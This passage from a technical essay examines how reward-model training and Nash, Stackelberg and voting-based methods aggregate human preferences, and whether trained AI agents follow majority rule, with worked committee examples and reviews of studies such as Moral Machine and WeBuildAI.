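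$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Suppose the base model produces A, B and C equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model produces B 51 percent of the time, A 38 percent and C 11 percent. With $\beta = 10$, it produces B about 95 percent of the time, A less than 5 percent and C almost never. The annotators' preferences and the reward model are the same in both cases.

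The base model's probabilities still affect the result. If it produces A nine times as often as B, A remains between six and seven times as likely after training with $\beta = 1$, even though B's score is higher. With $\beta = 10$, B becomes more than twice as likely as A. So the Borda ranking determines which responses gain most relative to the base model, while the strength of optimisation controls how far those gains override the base model's original probabilities.

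Magnifying differences in score can help an agent defer to the majority. In a choice between A and B alone, the three-to-two split gives A a lead of 0.41, and the trained model picks A 60 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98 percent of the time with $\beta = 10$. An agent that defers to the majority should pick A every time, so stronger optimisation brings it closer to that aim. But when the fitted scores are in the wrong order, stronger optimisation moves the agent further from the majority's choice. It also magnifies errors from small samples and stray paraphrases just as much as real differences in preference.

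### Majority labels

If all five members compare A with B, the developer can keep all five labels or replace them with one label for the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects use majority labels, treating the minority's answers as noise.

This small change turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule. The proof above still works, but $p(x,y)$ is now 1 if a majority prefers $x$ and 0 if a majority prefers $y$, so the left side of the key equation counts the contests that $x$ wins. In the committee, A wins two contests, B one and C none. The fitted scores now rank A first, as a majority would want, and any Condorcet winner will come first in the same way. (An option that wins every contest has no finite best score, because raising its score always lowers the loss a little further. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores for such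 cases, which keeps the scores finite and doesn't affect their order.)

Majority labels record only the winner of each comparison, so A's three-to-two win over B looks the same in the data as B's unanimous win over C. In the committee whose majorities run in a cycle, all three options tie under Copeland's rule and get the same score, so the policy step leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The base model's earlier training therefore determines which option the system favors. If the developer had kept all the labels, the fitted model would have ranked the options by Borda score, with B first.

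Training can also keep more information about disagreement than the standard method does. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of possible scores for each response, so that a wide spread can reveal a divisive response. They tested the method on a dataset that mixed labels from annotators who had judged helpfulness with labels from others who had judged harmlessness. The method detected that something was missing from the data. When they also marked down responses with uncertain scores, the reward model became much less likely to favour the harmful answers that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) are meant to produce. This cautious rule may be good for safety, but it gives a minority's objection extra weight and so moves away from majority rule.

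### One annotator per comparison

Collecting several labels per comparison costs several times as much as collecting one, so Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses. Their conclusion seems to contradict the Borda result. They prove that, under this assumption, the fitted scores respect pairwise majorities. If one response beats all the others, it gets the highest score, and if the comparisons form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. They offer this to explain why the method works so well in practice.

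The two results are compatible. With a single label per pair, $p(x,y)$ can only be 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the share of contests it wins, which is also what Copeland's rule counts. The fit still follows the Borda count, but on such data the two rules always give the same ranking.

The "majority" in each contest, however, is now one person. Suppose the developer draws a committee member at random for each of the three pairs. B always beats C, whoever does the labelling. The other two contests can go four ways:

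| Recorded result | Probability | Highest fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 36% | A |
| B beats A, and A beats C | 24% | B |
| B beats A, and C beats A | 16% | B |
| A beats B, and C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

A, the committee's Condorcet winner, comes first only 36 percent of the time, while B comes first 40 percent. The theorem holds in every row because it applies to the recorded labels, not to the whole committee's preferences. If one member ranks all three responses, the fitted scores match that member's ranking, so A comes first 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent.

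Real reward models also learn from many prompts together. Suppose a thousand prompts raise essentially the same question, and a randomly chosen member labels each comparison. About 600 of the labels comparing A with B will favour A, as will about 600 of those comparing A with C, and all of those comparing B with C will favour B. A reward model that gives the same scores across all thousand prompts is therefore fitted to the committee's split preferences, and it ranks B first, as in the Borda result. The single-annotator theorem applies only if the model can score each prompt separately. Since developers build reward models to generalise across prompts, the Borda result is probably the better guide to what happens on questions that come up often.

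Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels, and recommend that developers who can afford several annotators use majority labels. The theorem also seems to explain the method's success less well than a simpler account does. Halpern and colleagues note that the method has done well on tasks where annotators mostly agree, and when everyone agrees, any sensible voting rule gives the same answer.

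A single label may not represent even one person's settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts scored by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful content, the figure was about a third. Some of these inconsistencies may reflect real differences between the prompts. But under Xiao and colleagues' assumption, one annotator can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fit then gives all three the same score, so it does not reflect even a preference that nobody in the data disputes.

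### When responses can't have separate scores

The Borda theorem lets the developer set each response's score freely. A working reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and adjusting it to fit one comparison changes other scores too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, began the formal study of this problem with the simplest case, a linear reward:

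$$r(x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers, often taken from inside a language model, that describes the response, and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each number. The developer can adjust only the weights.

With this restriction, training can reverse a preference that every member shares. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, place three answers on a line at 0, 1 and 2. Suppose these numbers represent short, medium and long answers, and all five committee members like the medium answer best and the short one least. The reward is $\theta$ times the length. A positive $\theta$ gives the long answer the highest score and a negative $\theta$ gives the short one the highest score, so no value puts the medium answer first. Minimising the logistic loss gives a $\theta$ of about 0.76 and scores of 0, 0.76 and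 1.51. The long answer scores higher than the medium one, although every member prefers the medium one, and an even longer answer would score higher than both.

No linear reward could have ranked these answers correctly, but Ge and colleagues proved that better features may not be enough to prevent the problem. Training can reverse a unanimous preference even when a linear reward fits each member's own ranking, so that any one member's weights would have respected the preference. The result holds for the logistic loss and a broad class of other convex losses. Their proof uses six answers and two blocs of voters. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that it contains one incorrect value, which can be corrected without losing the result.

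*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the mechanism with a single annotator who cares mostly about one feature, say accuracy, and a little about another, say detail. Answer A is much more detailed than B and equally accurate. Answer C is very slightly more accurate than B and very slightly less detailed. The annotator prefers A to C and C to B. If the total size of the weights is limited, putting almost all the weight on detail reduces the loss most, because two of the three comparisons involve A and a large difference in detail. The difference between B and C is too small to affect the total much, so C ends up below B even though the annotator prefers C. With several annotators, the limit doesn't have to be imposed, because large score gaps add a lot to the loss whenever some annotators take the other side, and this disagreement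 restrains the weights.

The same theorem covers failures of pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted reward to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form one and some choice of weights can produce it. Using majority labels restores this property for linear rewards but doesn't guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected. Ge and colleagues show that no linear rule can guarantee this if it uses only the direction of each majority, because a unanimous vote and a narrow one can have the same direction. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the options that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and takes the one with the best Copeland score. The rule satisfies both conditions if each member's ranking fits a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues note that it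 may return nothing without that assumption.

Larger reward models can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimous preferences can be reversed when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their proofs fix the model's size first, then construct a set of answers on which it fails. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 4 for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that such sets exist but don't show that developers are likely to encounter them, and the extension to the transformers developers use is still a conjecture. More detailed features can also expose more cycles. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of features on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number.

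Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence of how often reversals happen. They used a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four machine-written statements on a topic under discussion, and fitted linear rewards to 500 such rankings at a time, with 768 features per statement. The standard Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalises reversals directly, reduced these rates to 0.4 and 1.7 percent.

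These two rates probably have different causes. If each statement could have any score, the fitted scores would never reverse a unanimous preference, so the 2.2 percent must come from the linear restriction or from imperfect fitting. Some of the 22.7 percent would remain even without that restriction, because the Borda count itself overrides majorities. The comparison also favours the new method, because Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same preferences they had used for fitting, so it doesn't show how either reward would treat new statements.

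Developers can also change the data instead of the fitting method. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, the options in each pair differ by the same amount, and at least two voters differ. Pairwise majority consistency still fails, and they doubt that it is always desirable. With two blocs of voters, it requires the reward to match the larger bloc completely, so if one bloc grew from 49 to 51 percent, its ranking would replace the other's. They suggest that a blend of the two rankings would be better in many applications. A developer who wants majority deference can't accept the blend, because it would sometimes overrule the 51 percent.

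## Training a system to respect pairwise majorities

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it always produces a ranking. Majority preferences don't always form a ranking, and even when they do, the usual way of fitting the scores can put the majority's choice second. Researchers have tried to fix this either by dropping the scores and training the AI system to win head-to-head votes, or by keeping the scores and changing the loss.

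### The maximal lottery

When majorities run in a cycle, a majority will object to any option the agent picks. The agent can still choose at random in a way that no majority would object to before the draw. This kind of random choice is called a maximal lottery, and no other option or lottery beats it by majority on average. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn worked out its theory in 1984.

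The calculation starts from the majority margins. In the committee's cycle, two members rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Each entry below is the margin of the row's option over the column's.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

Now imagine two players who each secretly name an option. The player whose option has the majority collects the margin from the other, so one player's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game). A player who always names A will lose to an opponent who always names C, so it pays to be unpredictable. The maximal lottery is the safest way to mix: if $M(x,y)$ is the margin of $x$ over $y$, a lottery $p$ is maximal when

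$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q.$$

In the cycle, the lottery has to break even against each option:

- Against A: $0.2\,p_C - 0.2\,p_B = 0$, so B and C are equally likely.
- Against B: $0.2\,p_A - 0.6\,p_C = 0$, so A is three times as likely as C.
- Against C: $0.6\,p_B - 0.2\,p_A = 0$, so A is three times as likely as B.

The probabilities are therefore 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C. Since no single option beats this lottery, no mixture of options can beat it either. B would, however, beat an even three-way draw by an average margin of 0.13. A gets the largest share because only C beats it, and naming C is risky when B beats C so heavily.

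If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability one. If A is the Condorcet winner, it ties with a lottery whenever the lottery draws A, and a majority prefers A whenever the lottery draws something else. A therefore beats, on average, any lottery that sometimes draws another option, so only the lottery that always draws A passes the test. In the original committee, where three members rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the agent would always do A.

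*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends this rule for training language models, and cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that it is the only randomised rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. The adapted conditions are weak enough that removing one option can change the probabilities of the others. If the committee in the cycle strikes C off the list, A's probability rises from 60 to 100 percent and B's falls from 20 percent to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Removing an option does not affect the others if the lottery already gave it no chance, as with C in the original committee.

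### Nash learning from human feedback

With three options and five ballots, a computer can find the maximal lottery almost instantly. But a language model can produce far too many responses to list, so training has to approach the lottery indirectly. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this called Nash learning from human feedback. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

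The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can fit a preference model to human comparisons or use an existing language model as the judge. Unlike a set of scores, a preference model can represent a cycle, such as 60 percent of people preferring A to B, 80 percent preferring B to C and 60 percent preferring C to A.

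Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and the preference model estimates which one people would prefer. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For a single prompt with a limited set of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. This remains true when some people like several responses equally, as long as they choose between those at random. Developers therefore need to show the responses in random order, since someone with no preference may pick whichever comes first.

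In practice the policy plays against itself. In one common version, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them in pairs, and each response earns a reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins. Training makes the winners more likely, and the process repeats with new responses. A response's reward thus depends on what else the policy currently produces, whereas a reward model's score for that response stays fixed.

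As in standard training, a penalty keeps the policy close to the base model. Each player pays for its own distance:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

A larger $\tau$ means a stronger penalty. Halpern and colleagues note that this version of the game always has exactly one equilibrium.

The penalty can bring back the problem that Nash learning was meant to solve. For the original committee and a base model that produces A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium policy with $\tau = 0.1$ produces A 64 percent of the time, B 31 percent and C 5 percent. With $\tau = 1$, it produces B 37 percent of the time and A only 36 percent, because the opponent still produces C so often that B's unanimous win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. A overtakes B only when C makes up less than a fifth of the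 responses, the same threshold as for the Borda scores in standard training. So Nash learning follows the majority only if the developer lets the policy move far enough from the base model.

Training is also less certain to settle down. In a cycle, when a policy produces mostly A, its opponent does better by moving to C, which then makes B the better choice, and then A again. The average of all the versions may approach the equilibrium even while each version keeps changing, but running that average would require storing many copies of the model. Some newer methods have proofs that the final version converges. These proofs offer limited assurance for large models, because reinforcement learning lacks global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every case (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

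### Colour votes on a small model

*Jackpot!* tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. The only prompt asked for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. For each test, the researchers invented a population of voters and generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly picking a voter and two colours at random. They then trained one copy of Gemma with a reward model and another with self-play.

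In one test, the voters had the same preferences as the original committee, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. Standard training almost always produced red, while self-play almost always produced blue. When the researchers removed green, both methods produced blue. In another test, three equal groups formed a cycle. Self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard training converged on green, which was no more popular than the others.

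These results match the theory closely and show that self-play can find the right answer with a real language model. But the answers were single words, the prompt never changed, and the voters were perfectly consistent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a preference model can learn majorities from a few scattered comparisons and apply them to new questions. The test of irrelevant options was also easy. Blue was the Condorcet winner with or without green, so any method that reliably chooses Condorcet winners would have passed.

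### A first answer and a reply

Some applications can't tolerate random answers. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) make the players move in turn instead, as in the games the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied. A policy called the Leader answers first. Another, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to produce one that people would prefer. The Leader therefore learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Without penalties, it has nothing to gain from randomising, because the Follower will see its answer anyway.

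In the committee's cycle, A gets 40 percent of the votes against its strongest rival, C. B also gets 40 percent against its strongest rival, A, but C gets only 20 percent against B. The Leader should therefore choose A or B, and the theory doesn't determine which. Ranked pairs also ties A and B. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Leader chooses it and the Follower can do no better than repeat it.

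The Follower can also revise its own answers. In the cycle it replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A, so three answers cover every option. Pásztor and colleagues see this as an advantage when a model has learned from a crowd but serves one person, who may like an option that the crowd's majority rejected. It is less useful for an agent that has to act for the whole committee. A majority prefers each revision to the answer before it, but the revisions never end, so someone has to decide when to stop.

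Pásztor and colleagues trained models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The Leader did about as well as a policy trained with Nash learning, and the Follower consistently beat both Nash learning and standard training. The Follower also improved answers from models it had never trained with. The results are encouraging for answer quality, but the Follower has the advantage of seeing a draft, and the system must generate at least two answers each time it uses the Follower. Beating another method's answer also doesn't make an answer the group's choice, since every answer in a cycle loses to another one.

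### Changing the loss

Developers can also keep the reward model and change how training penalises mistakes. The standard logistic loss keeps growing as the rejected response's score rises further above the preferred one's. A gap of 5 points gives a penalty of about 5, and a gap of 10 gives a penalty of about 10. This makes lopsided contests influential, which is why B's score passes A's in the original committee.

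An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses that imitate majority rules instead. Their version of Kemeny's rule uses the penalty

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ controls how smooth the curve is. This penalty never exceeds 1, however wrong the scores are. As $s$ shrinks, it approaches 1 for every comparison that the scores get wrong and 0 for every comparison they get right, so the total simply counts disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimises. For the original committee, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with four of the fifteen pairwise preferences and B, A, C disagrees with five. A comes first, as the majority wants.

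An and colleagues also offer a loss meant to imitate Copeland's rule. It passes the gap between the scores through an S-shaped curve and adds a small penalty for large gaps. A short calculation suggests that with a very sharp curve the loss approaches Kemeny's rule, although they present it as approaching Copeland's. Each comparison adds −1 if the scores agree with it and +1 if they don't, so the total rises with the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimizes. With a gentle curve and a strong penalty on gaps, the best scores follow the Borda count. The proof in *Differential Voting* does count wins, as Copeland's rule requires, but it uses the fitted scores rather than the votes to decide who wins. Getting Kemeny's rule instead of Copeland's may not matter much for majority deference, because both put a Condorcet winner first.

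The experiments used invented preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. The new losses usually found the Condorcet winner when its lead was stable, while the logistic loss often missed it. An and colleagues also report that the logistic loss stayed far from Kemeny's ranking even when all the preferences came from one consistent set of utilities. This is hard to explain, because a better option then does better against every opponent. The Borda and Kemeny rankings therefore agree, and the logistic loss should find both given enough data. At least part of its poor performance probably comes from sampling or fitting rather than the voting rule.

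Unlike majority labels, the Kemeny loss doesn't need several people to label the same pair. But its curve is nearly flat at both ends, so training hardly corrects a pair of scores that starts out badly wrong. Finding an exact Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every long list of options. And a reward model that can't represent the right ranking will end up with the closest one it can represent. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that voting principles built into training as soft constraints can fail silently. A developer who uses such a loss should therefore check the fitted scores against the majorities in the data.

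### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons show which option people prefer but give little information about how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much total welfare a training method can lose as a result. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means people may get only a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

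The model gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option. When someone compares two options, the chance that they pick $x$ over $y$ is $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\eta$ measures how decisively people choose. With $\eta = 10$, a person picks the option they value more 73 percent of the time if the difference in utility is 0.1, and almost always if it is 1. This randomness helps because it reveals something about how strongly people feel. If people always picked the option they valued more, however small the difference, the Borda count's distortion could be infinite.

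Even so, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose one person in a group of 21 values A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other twenty value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. With $\eta = 10$, the first person picks A almost every time, and the other twenty pick it 47.5 percent of the time because their preference against it is weak. A therefore wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other options are also even, so if each person answers only one question, the data don't distinguish A from the other options, even though A has a total utility of 1 and each alternative has only 0.2.

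Gölz and colleagues prove that this example is as bad as it has to get. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - 1/2},$$

which is about 5 for $\eta = 10$ and approaches $\eta/2$ as $\eta$ grows. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons on average against any permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Writing $U$ for average utility, Gölz and colleagues show that the share of people who pick $x$ over $y$ satisfies

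$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(x) - \left(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\right)U(y).$$

If we replace $x$ with Nash learning's policy and $y$ with the best policy, the left side can't be negative on average. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $D$ times that of Nash learning's policy.

Standard training has weaker guarantees:

| Method | No penalty for leaving the base model | With a limit on distance from the base model |
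|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| Standard training | At least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, and at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential result depends on an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the base model. Suppose that 9,998 people out of 10,000 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, that the other two value B at 1 and A and C at 0, and that nearly all the comparisons involve C. With $\eta = 10$, B beats C in about 2.5 comparisons out of 10,000 and A beats C in about 2.2, so B scores slightly higher than A. But the base model almost never produces C, and the limit on distance from the base model keeps it that way. Training can therefore only choose between A and B, and it chooses B, which gives people about 500 times less utility on average than A would. Nash learning would choose A,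 because A beats B in 73 percent of their direct comparisons.

This happens only if C appears in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as A or B. A developer who collects comparisons of the base model's own responses would avoid such a mismatch, but one who reuses comparisons of another model's responses might not. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly standard training can do when the comparisons and the base model match.

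In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, returned to this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. The paper analyses standard training with rewards clipped to keep extreme scores from dominating, and focuses on the mismatch between the comparisons and the base model. It concludes in its subtitle that standard training "Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". This suggests that the exponential result may be due more to careless data collection than to the method itself.

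It doesn't make standard training suitable for majority deference, however, because distortion measures total welfare, not agreement with the majority. The two aims can conflict. In the group of 21, asking each person several questions might reveal that one of them always picks A. But if A's support is just below half, A is a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every head-to-head vote. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound $D$ still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser no more than an equal share of the probability. An agent that follows the majority would give it none, so the bound applies to that agent no matter how many questions each person is asked.

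### The costs of following majorities

Language models randomise naturally, but this is awkward when the model acts for a committee. If the agent draws again each time someone asks, the same question will get different answers. The committee could have it draw once and record the result, but whichever option it draws, a majority will still prefer another. The members may also want a way to check that the draw was random.

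Whoever controls a model's temperature setting can also change the lottery's odds without changing the votes or the training. Developers often lower the temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the committee's 60, 20 and 20 percent become 82, 9 and 9 percent for one-word answers. At zero, the agent always does A.

Near-duplicates cause less trouble than in standard training. If a developer adds exact copies of A, the copies share A's probability and the other options keep theirs. But Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can change the lottery, however close the approximation. Suppose 50.1 percent of a large electorate prefers B to A, so B gets probability one. Someone then rewrites A slightly, and the new wording beats both the old one and B with 50.1 percent of the vote, so it gets probability one and B gets zero. Any strict majority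 rule is this sensitive when the vote is close, so a small error in the preference model can also reverse the agent's choice completely.

Using a preference model with self-play also takes more computation than using a reward model. With eight responses to a prompt, a reward model has to calculate eight scores, while a preference model that compares every pair has to make 28 judgments. Self-play needs new responses throughout training because the opponent keeps changing. A committee with a short list of options can avoid this extra computation if its members vote. Its agent can then count the ballots, choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise calculate the lottery directly from the margins, without any further training.

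## Predicting how members would vote

A committee's agent may make hundreds of small decisions a day, and the members won't vote on every one. The agent can try to follow the majority by learning what each member tends to prefer and predicting how they would vote on each new question. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) calls this approach virtual democracy and notes that researchers have applied it to self-driving cars, food donations and kidney exchange.

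### Four steps from comparisons to a choice

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which will kill someone whatever it does. They meant it only for cases where no technical solution can prevent the harm and the law doesn't determine what the car should do.

The first step is to collect comparisons. These came from Moral Machine, a website that shows each visitor 13 dilemmas and asks which of two outcomes they prefer. The dataset holds 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Twenty-three numbers describe each outcome. They cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many victims there are of each of 20 types (such as girl, male athlete or dog), and how many there are in total.

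The second step is to fit a separate model to each voter. Voter $i$ has a list of weights $\beta_i$, one for each number, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum $\beta_i \cdot x$. The chance that the voter prefers $x$ to $z$ is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. A gap of 1 between two scores gives the higher one an 84 percent chance. The system chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

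The third step combines the voters' models by averaging their weights. A car in an emergency has a split second to decide and can't run 1.3 million models, so the averaging happens in advance. In the fourth step, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest-scoring one.

The last step doesn't use a voting rule, because Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule wouldn't matter. If voters' rankings came from the averaged model, the option with the highest average score would win or tie under plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule. The same is true of any other rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike (May's conditions of anonymity and neutrality) and never penalises an option for gaining support. The rules agree because the averaged model gives everyone the same underlying scores and treats all remaining differences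 as noise.

The averaged model can therefore overrule a majority. Suppose three committee members prefer A to B with a gap of 0.2 each, and two prefer B to A with a gap of 2 each. The average gap is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.2 - 2 \times 2}{5} = -0.68,$$

so the system picks B. This is closer to adding up utilities than to counting votes. It also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because consistent answers lead to larger fitted weights.

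### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the method on invented voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters and five options, the system found the right winner 84.3 percent of the time after learning from 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent after learning from 100. In a separate test of the averaging step, accuracy rose to 93.9 percent as the number of voters grew.

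The researchers couldn't repeat the first test on the Moral Machine data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would choose in a new dilemma, so they could test only the averaging. They drew sample votes from the individual fitted models, found the Borda winner, and checked whether the averaged model picked the same outcome. Across 3,000 test cases, it did so 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

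These figures measure how closely the averaged model matches the sampled votes, not how accurate the whole system is. If the individual models are wrong, both will be wrong, and may still agree. The individual models are probably rough, since 14 answers can't determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data, and report that later work by Kim and colleagues predicted comparisons better by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution.

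The test also can't detect the kind of failure in the committee example. In the sampled votes, a member with a weak preference votes almost at random. The three who slightly prefer A would vote for it 58 percent of the time, while the two who strongly prefer B would vote for B 98 percent of the time. A would get only 36 percent of the sampled votes, so the test would count choosing B as a success.

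### What averaging gives a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies how often the averaging step gives the minority its way when a population's two groups disagree. The minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. The paper assumes that everyone in a group has the same weights, that both groups' weights have the same overall size, and that dilemmas vary evenly in every direction.

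The answer depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the two groups' weights, which also determines how often they disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all dilemmas, and at 180 degrees about all of them. The average points somewhere between the two groups, at an angle $\psi$ from the majority, where

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha \sin\varphi}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\cos\varphi}.$$

The minority wins a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputes, which gives these results when everyone is truthful:

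| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 26% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. Feffer and colleagues regard this as unfair to the minority, but for an agent meant to follow the majority, the minority wins too often. The larger group should win every dispute between the two, yet a 40 percent minority can win more than a third of them.

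Averaging also rewards false reports. The minority can pull the average towards itself by exaggerating how it differs from the majority, and the majority can always choose a report that cancels the pull exactly. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, where neither group wants to change its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposite in their views, no stable outcome exists. For a 40 percent minority, this happens once the angle between the two groups' views reaches about 138 degrees. These results assume that people can report any weights. Visitors to Moral Machine could only answer dilemmas, which would make it harder to exaggerate precisely.

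Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements. One picks a person at random and uses that person's weights, so each group wins disputes in proportion to its size and nobody gains by lying. The other takes the median of each weight separately. With two groups, the median always equals the majority's weight, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is truthful. Feffer and colleagues count this against the median, but majority deference requires it, and in their model the median gives neither group a reason to lie.

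### Dividing donated food

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), applied the method to choosing who receives donations from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches surplus food from shops with organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff were already making this choice by hand every day, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

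Over a year, Lee and colleagues built models of 23 stakeholders: three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each stakeholder compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. Many later compared 50 to 100 more pairs. For each new donation, every stakeholder's model ranks all eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

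The votes were unequal because all but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. Their suggested shares averaged 46 percent for staff, 24 percent for recipients, 19 percent for volunteers and 11 percent for donors. With these weights, each staff member's vote counted about eight times as much as each donor's. The system is a good example of predicted voting, but the unequal votes and the Borda count make it a poor example of majority rule.

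Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the staff had made.

| | Staff | Algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | – |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | – |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without lengthening the trips. But the simulation measured the quality of the distribution, not the accuracy of the predicted votes. Choosing at random, which ignores everyone's preferences, produced an even more equal distribution.

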